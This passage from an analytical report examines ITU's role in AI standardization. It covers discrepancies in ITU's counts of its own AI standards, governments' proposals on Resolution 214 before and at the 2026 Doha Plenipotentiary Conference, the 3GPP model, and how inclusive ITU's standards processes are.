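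Onoe values the database mainly as a tool for coordination. He was asked at the launch whether it would be useful and answered "Of course, yes". He said no single organization could cover all areas of technology, so standards bodies had to complement one another. He told the Tokyo audience that he had heard of conflicts between standards bodies in the past, but that they now cooperated. He has twice said the database gives a "full picture" of the standards.

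That claim is too strong. Seven organizations are a good start, but the Advisory Body wanted national and international bodies generally to take part, and industry groups do much of the work on AI standards. One such group, C2PA, the coalition behind Content Credentials, is not among the seven, although its format may appear in the database as an ISO draft.

Others on the launch panel were more cautious. Philippe Metzger, the head of IEC, called the database a "stepping stone" and said that standards bodies would be judged by "real outcomes". Kathleen Kramer, then IEEE's president, compared the hopes for cooperation to world peace, which everyone favours without knowing how to get there. The best evidence for the database came from Paul Gaskell, a British official, who said that users of a similar catalogue at the UK's AI Standards Hub found that it improved awareness and understanding of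 AI standards. That is a good reason to build a catalogue, but it doesn't show that people go on to use the standards they find, which is the test Onoe set in Tokyo.

### How many AI standards does ITU have?

ITU officials have given very different figures for the organization's own AI standards:

| Date | Source | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Onoe, in Digital Watch | over 100 published, around 120 under development |
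| October 2024 | ITU's announcement, in IT Edge News | over 100 published, over 150 under development |
| March 2025 | Lamanauskas | 120 published, 130 under development |
| December 2025 | Onoe | over 400 AI-related standards |
| March 2026 | ITU | over 470 standards and related publications, published or in development |

It is very unlikely that the number of published AI standards more than tripled between March and December 2025, although the figures suggest it. ITU would have had to publish about 280 of them in nine months. Onoe said in the same lecture that ITU-T had approved more than 300 Recommendations and supplements in the past year on all its subjects, from cybersecurity to telephone numbering, so nearly all of those would have had to be about AI.

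The figures more likely cover different things. The March 2026 total includes drafts and "related publications" as well as finished standards. With drafts included, the March 2025 figure would be 250 rather than 120. In Tokyo, Onoe spoke as if the 400 standards already existed. He didn't explain how he counted them, but his figure fits the broader category much better.

Even so, a rise from 250 to over 470 in a year is large. Some of it is probably real growth, and some probably comes from counting more kinds of standards as AI standards. In the 2026 report, ITU credits its multimedia study group alone with more than 150 AI-related Recommendations, which is more than the total Lamanauskas gave for the whole organization a year earlier.

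The Advisory Body seems to have defined AI standards more narrowly than ITU did. If ITU alone had over 100 published AI standards in May 2024, as Onoe said, the Advisory Body's total of 117 would leave at most 16 for ISO, IEC and IEEE together. So low a number is hard to believe, because these organizations were already producing AI standards through a dedicated committee.

The definition matters because many of ITU's AI standards are about using AI rather than governing it. The 2026 report covers work on running 5G networks with machine learning, predicting the quality of speech on a call and compressing images, as well as work on security threats and identity for AI agents. All of this can count as AI standards work, but only part of it would help a government enforce a rule on AI.

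## How far ITU's role in AI should reach

Onoe claims a fairly modest role for ITU. He presents it as one inclusive standards body among several that share the work on AI, and he doesn't appear to have asked member states for any authority over AI.

The case for a large ITU role is stronger than Onoe usually makes it. Almost every government already belongs to ITU, including those of countries with no AI industry and little say elsewhere, and a new organization would need years to build the same membership. AI services also reach their users over networks that follow ITU standards. The case against is that ITU's expertise is in telecommunications, that governments make the final decisions there, and that other organizations already do much of the work.

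### Governments that looked to ITU

ITU's main resolution on AI is Resolution 214, which member states adopted in 2022. Six proposals to change it reached the 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha. One came from the United States, and the other five came from the African group, the European group, the Arab states, Australia, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant, calls those five modest in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, but he was arguing against the US proposal, so he had some reason to make the others look harmless.

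African governments raised ITU's role in AI governance most directly. In January 2026, their regional group included it in a list of key issues, according to the African Telecommunications Union (ATU, 2026). By the end of April, AI was one of 12 priority areas (ATU, 2026). Neither list includes details of what these governments wanted ITU to do.

A group of former Soviet states that includes Russia also had "study and standardization" of AI among its priorities, according to RCC (2026). But it submitted none of the six proposals. The Asia-Pacific group's secretary-general said in APT's *Welcome Remarks of SG* (2026) that the Doha decisions on AI governance and other subjects would "define how humanity navigates the next decade". The group's members were still discussing the AI resolution in April, according to APT (2026). They probably never agreed on a common text, since Australia submitted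 one proposal and China, India and Viet Nam submitted another.

Egypt had more success at ITU's 2025 development conference in Azerbaijan, where it proposed a resolution on AI that directs ITU's development sector to provide technical assistance and training, mainly to developing countries. Members adopted it after more than ten days of negotiations, in which Egypt had to address the concerns of regional groups and individual countries, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. This is the clearest case of a government asking for a larger ITU role in AI and getting it, although the role is limited to helping countries build skills and doesn't include setting rules.

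China has led a more ambitious effort on standards. With help from India, Malaysia and Iran, it coordinated an Asia-Pacific proposal for ITU-T to work on AI "safety and trustworthiness", listed in APT's *New Res (AI)*. Even this proposal covered only AI in telecommunications and other ICTs. So there was plenty of interest in a larger role for ITU, but little sign that governments wanted it to regulate AI in general.

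### The EU and the Internet Society

EU ministers agreed their positions for Doha on 8 June 2026. They support ITU's role in AI "within its mandate", according to the Council of the EU's *EU-holdninger, der skal indtages med henblik på ITU's plenipotentiærkonference 2026* (2026). They want ITU to keep working with other UN agencies on the benefits of trustworthy AI for sustainable development, citing the AI for Good summits as an example. They also want ITU's results to fit existing regulation and its work not to overlap with that of other organizations.

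This supports roughly what ITU does now. The EU has its own reason for caution. European standards bodies are writing the standards that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and a different ITU standard on the same subject could complicate that. The EU also doesn't want an increase in the cash value of the unit ITU uses to set members' contributions, while ITU's secretariat has been seeking more money for AI. A larger role would therefore have to be paid for through voluntary funding or cuts elsewhere.

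The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open Internet and supports the IETF, warned in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) that governments might use the Doha conference to expand ITU's authority over Internet governance, Internet standards and network architecture. But in the paper's only sentence that takes a position on AI, the Society supports ITU studies on AI that stay within ITU's "technical remit" and don't duplicate work elsewhere.

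Much of the debate over ITU's mandate before Doha was about the Internet rather than AI. For example, two days before the conference opened, a group of African countries proposed changes to how ITU reviews its treaty on international telecommunications, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. A government's position on that treaty is poor evidence of what it wants for AI.

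The two disputes could still overlap. The Internet Society opposes a larger ITU mandate in cybersecurity, and ITU's new work on AI agents belongs to its security study group. If that work extended to the protocols agents use to communicate, the Society would probably regard it as a job for the IETF. For now, the terms of reference of ITU's focus group on agents exclude work on those protocols.

### The American reversal

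The United States has changed its position more than anyone else. In 2022 it and Canada submitted one of the proposals that became Resolution 214. In 2024 it joined Australia and Canada in proposing an ITU-T resolution on AI "in support of telecommunications/ICTs" in *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies*. The resolution that members adopted in New Delhi has almost the same title. The United States had therefore itself proposed the limit to telecommunications and ICTs.

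The second Trump administration has opposed UN involvement in AI governance more generally. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. When the General Assembly approved the Scientific Panel in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, according to AP (2026).

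The US proposal for Doha applied this view to ITU. According to Rutkowski, it would have prohibited ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics, removed references to shared concerns, and replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout Resolution 214. If that last change were taken literally, the resolution would cover little of the AI that telecom companies use, such as software that manages network traffic.

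The United States objected to AI governance in particular and was not trying to rewrite ITU's basic purpose. Its March *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) included no changes to the organization's Constitution or Convention.

There is a reasonable argument for such a ban. Governments disagree about what AI should be allowed to say and do, and a telecommunications agency has no special competence to settle those disagreements. If ITU takes sides, it could lose some of the trust that makes companies and governments follow its network standards.

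The ban would be hard to apply. A format for labelling AI-generated video is a technical standard, but it also supports regulation once a government requires the label. Under a strict reading, ITU might be allowed to help design the format but not to publish a checklist for regulators who want to use it, although its authenticity collaboration has published such a checklist. Onoe's main argument is that standards put governance into practice, so the US proposal would have ruled out much of what he thinks ITU's AI standards are for.

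### What the Doha conference decided

The conference ended on 27 November 2026 with an agreement that covers AI. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists promoting "the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies" among the delegates' priorities. Delegates also agreed to support international AI standards and best practices "for more efficient, resilient" ICTs, and to help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI.

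Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) described the result as an expansion of ITU's work on AI. The amount of work may have grown, but the published wording doesn't clearly widen its subject. The standards are meant to improve ICTs, which is close to the limit that members set in New Delhi. Governance, regulation and ethics do not appear in the AI priority.

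The wording mostly favours those who wanted ITU to stay within its technical field, including the EU and the Internet Society. Developing countries gained a commitment to training, similar to what Egypt had sought the year before. The phrase about secure and interoperable use is looser, so a member that wanted ITU-T to work on identity for AI agents, for instance, could cite it even if the agents had little to do with running a network.

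The United States seems to have got part of what it wanted. The priority still refers to AI rather than "super intelligence", and members still want ITU to support AI standards. Governance isn't mentioned, but that could be because the US succeeded, because members compromised or only because the summary is short. The conference's provisional Final Acts, which 158 of the 179 participating states signed, would help settle this, but only authorized ITU users can read them, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

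Governments can reopen the question at ITU-T's next assembly in 2028. The Ghana Chamber of Telecommunications reported that African states have held a first preparatory meeting in Accra, with AI governance on the agenda.

### Should ITU write the standards?

3GPP, the source of Onoe's main example, LTE, is a partnership of regional standards bodies in which companies' engineers do most of the drafting. ITU's part in 4G was different, and it belonged to the radio sector, not to the sector that Onoe's bureau serves. The work went roughly like this:

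1. ITU's members agreed on minimum requirements, such as data speeds, without prescribing how to meet them.
2. 3GPP developed an improved version of LTE, called LTE-Advanced, that met the requirements.
3. Independent groups evaluated the candidate technologies. In 2012 ITU recognized LTE-Advanced as a 4G standard, along with a rival based on WiMAX.
4. Most operators and manufacturers chose LTE, and WiMAX faded.

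So the standard behind the adoption cycle that Onoe describes is evidence for a division of labour. Governments helped set the goal, industry wrote the specification, and market competition decided which standard won. The EU wants to keep a similar arrangement for 6G. The Council of the EU supports a global framework developed in close cooperation with standards bodies, including 3GPP.

A similar division could work for some AI standards. For example, governments could agree at ITU that a label on an AI-generated video must survive when a platform compresses the file, and leave the label's design to an industry group such as C2PA. This would use ITU's wide membership without requiring its study groups to keep up with every new model.

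But ITU had an advantage in mobile networks that it lacks in AI. Phones need radio spectrum, and governments agree at ITU on which frequency bands mobile networks may use. Equipment makers therefore had a strong reason to care about ITU's requirements. AI developers need nothing comparable from ITU, so ITU's recognition of an AI standard would matter much less unless regulators or large customers asked for it.

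In autumn 2026, three of 3GPP's partners, ETSI, South Korea's TTA and Japan's TTC, agreed to explore an industry-led alliance for AI modelled on 3GPP. The alliance would not have to compete with ITU, since ETSI and TTA already contribute to ITU's database of AI standards. Onoe thinks standards bodies should complement one another, so he has little reason to object, although ITU might end up with the smaller role.

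The alliance is only an idea so far. 3GPP also includes standards bodies from the United States, China and India. An AI alliance without the American and Chinese bodies would not represent the countries where most of the leading developers are based.

Gill's warning against centralizing standards work while AI is still taking shape applies to such an alliance as well as to ITU. 3GPP could concentrate the work in one place because the mobile industry knew what it was building and every phone had to connect to every network. A medical diagnosis tool and a video generator share no such requirement. An alliance would probably work better for a narrower task, such as standardizing how AI agents prove whom they act for, than for AI as a whole.

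### Whose voices are heard

Onoe wrote that at ITU "all participants' voices are heard". Even if this is true, many of the people a standard affects may not be participants.

Every member state has a seat in ITU-T. Companies, universities and civil society groups can also join, but they generally pay an annual fee, and individuals can't join. Non-members can take part in focus groups, but not in the study groups that draft the standards. The Internet Society contrasts this kind of system with the IETF, where anyone can help develop a protocol with "no membership or fees required". The difference is real, though the Internet Society supports the IETF and so has an interest in the comparison.

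The gap is wider at the Plenipotentiary Conference, where governments decide what ITU should work on. Companies and other non-government members of ITU's sectors attend as observers without a vote. They generally don't chair meetings and have few chances to speak in the main sessions, but they can join ad hoc meetings and talk to delegates. A human rights group that thought ITU shouldn't work on some area of AI would have to persuade a government to make the case.

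The UN human rights office reported in 2023, in *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies*, that costs, the long commitment required and a lack of technical expertise make it hard for civil society to take part. These barriers exist at standards bodies in general, including some with more open rules than ITU's, because someone still has to pay an expert to follow a draft for months or years.

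Civil society groups find it easier to take part in ITU's public events. In July 2026, members of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of such groups, took part in a UN forum on the information society that ITU coordinates. APC's *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026) describes a session on measuring gender equality in AI governance. A good discussion at the forum may change delegates' views, but it doesn't add text to a standard.

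ITU's best reply is that openness to individuals is only one kind of inclusion. A small country may have no engineers who take part in the IETF or work for a company in 3GPP. At ITU, its government can submit proposals, and it can oppose a text that concerns public policy. For such a country, an organization with formal seats for governments may well be more inclusive than one open to anyone with the skills and an employer willing to pay.

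Countries that belong to ITU don't always take part. Participants in the Seoul summit came from only about a quarter of its member states. ITU's long-running Bridging the Standardization Gap programme helps developing countries take a larger part by training delegates to write proposals and negotiate. ITU also offers fellowships that help some delegates attend meetings. The training that governments agreed on in Doha could add to this if it covers how to develop AI standards as well as how to use AI.

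These measures mostly help officials and engineers from poorer countries. They do much less for groups representing, for example, journalists who need to publish a video without revealing who filmed it. The Seoul Statement's commitment on human rights doesn't guarantee such groups a role in drafting standards. The best evidence for Onoe's claim would be a record, for each AI standard, of which countries and groups sent proposals and which proposals changed the text.
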